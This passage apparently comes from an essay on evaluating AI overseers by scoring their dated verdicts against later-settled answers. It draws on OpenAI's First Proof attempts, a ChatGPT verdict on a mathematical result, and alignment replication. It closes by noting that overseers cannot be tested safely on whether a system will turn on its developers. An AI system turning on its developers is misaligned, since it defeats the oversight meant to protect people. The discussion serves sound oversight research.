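Parts of this have already happened informally. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. It published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Experts' later conclusions could be used to score earlier verdicts on the attempts, if anyone had recorded them. The mathematician in Information Age also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results among the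 722, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". Mathematicians will probably be able to score this dated verdict by an AI overseer one day, though a single verdict is weak evidence.

Researchers may be able to use unsettled cases as well as settled ones. Yin and colleagues also show how to combine specialists' judgements about which options are wrong with a small number of confirmed answers, giving more weight to whichever estimate is more precise. They tested the method on existing question sets with known answers. It wouldn't apply directly to a proof, which has no options to rule out.

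Some alignment research could also provide delayed answers. Before Anthropic's researchers tried one of their agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, they could have asked overseers to predict whether the gains on small models would carry over, then scored the predictions against the result. Researchers could do the same with any claim that another team plans to replicate. They can't safely test overseers this way on the claim that a new system won't turn on its developers, because the event that proves an overseer wrong may be the disaster she was supposed to prevent.
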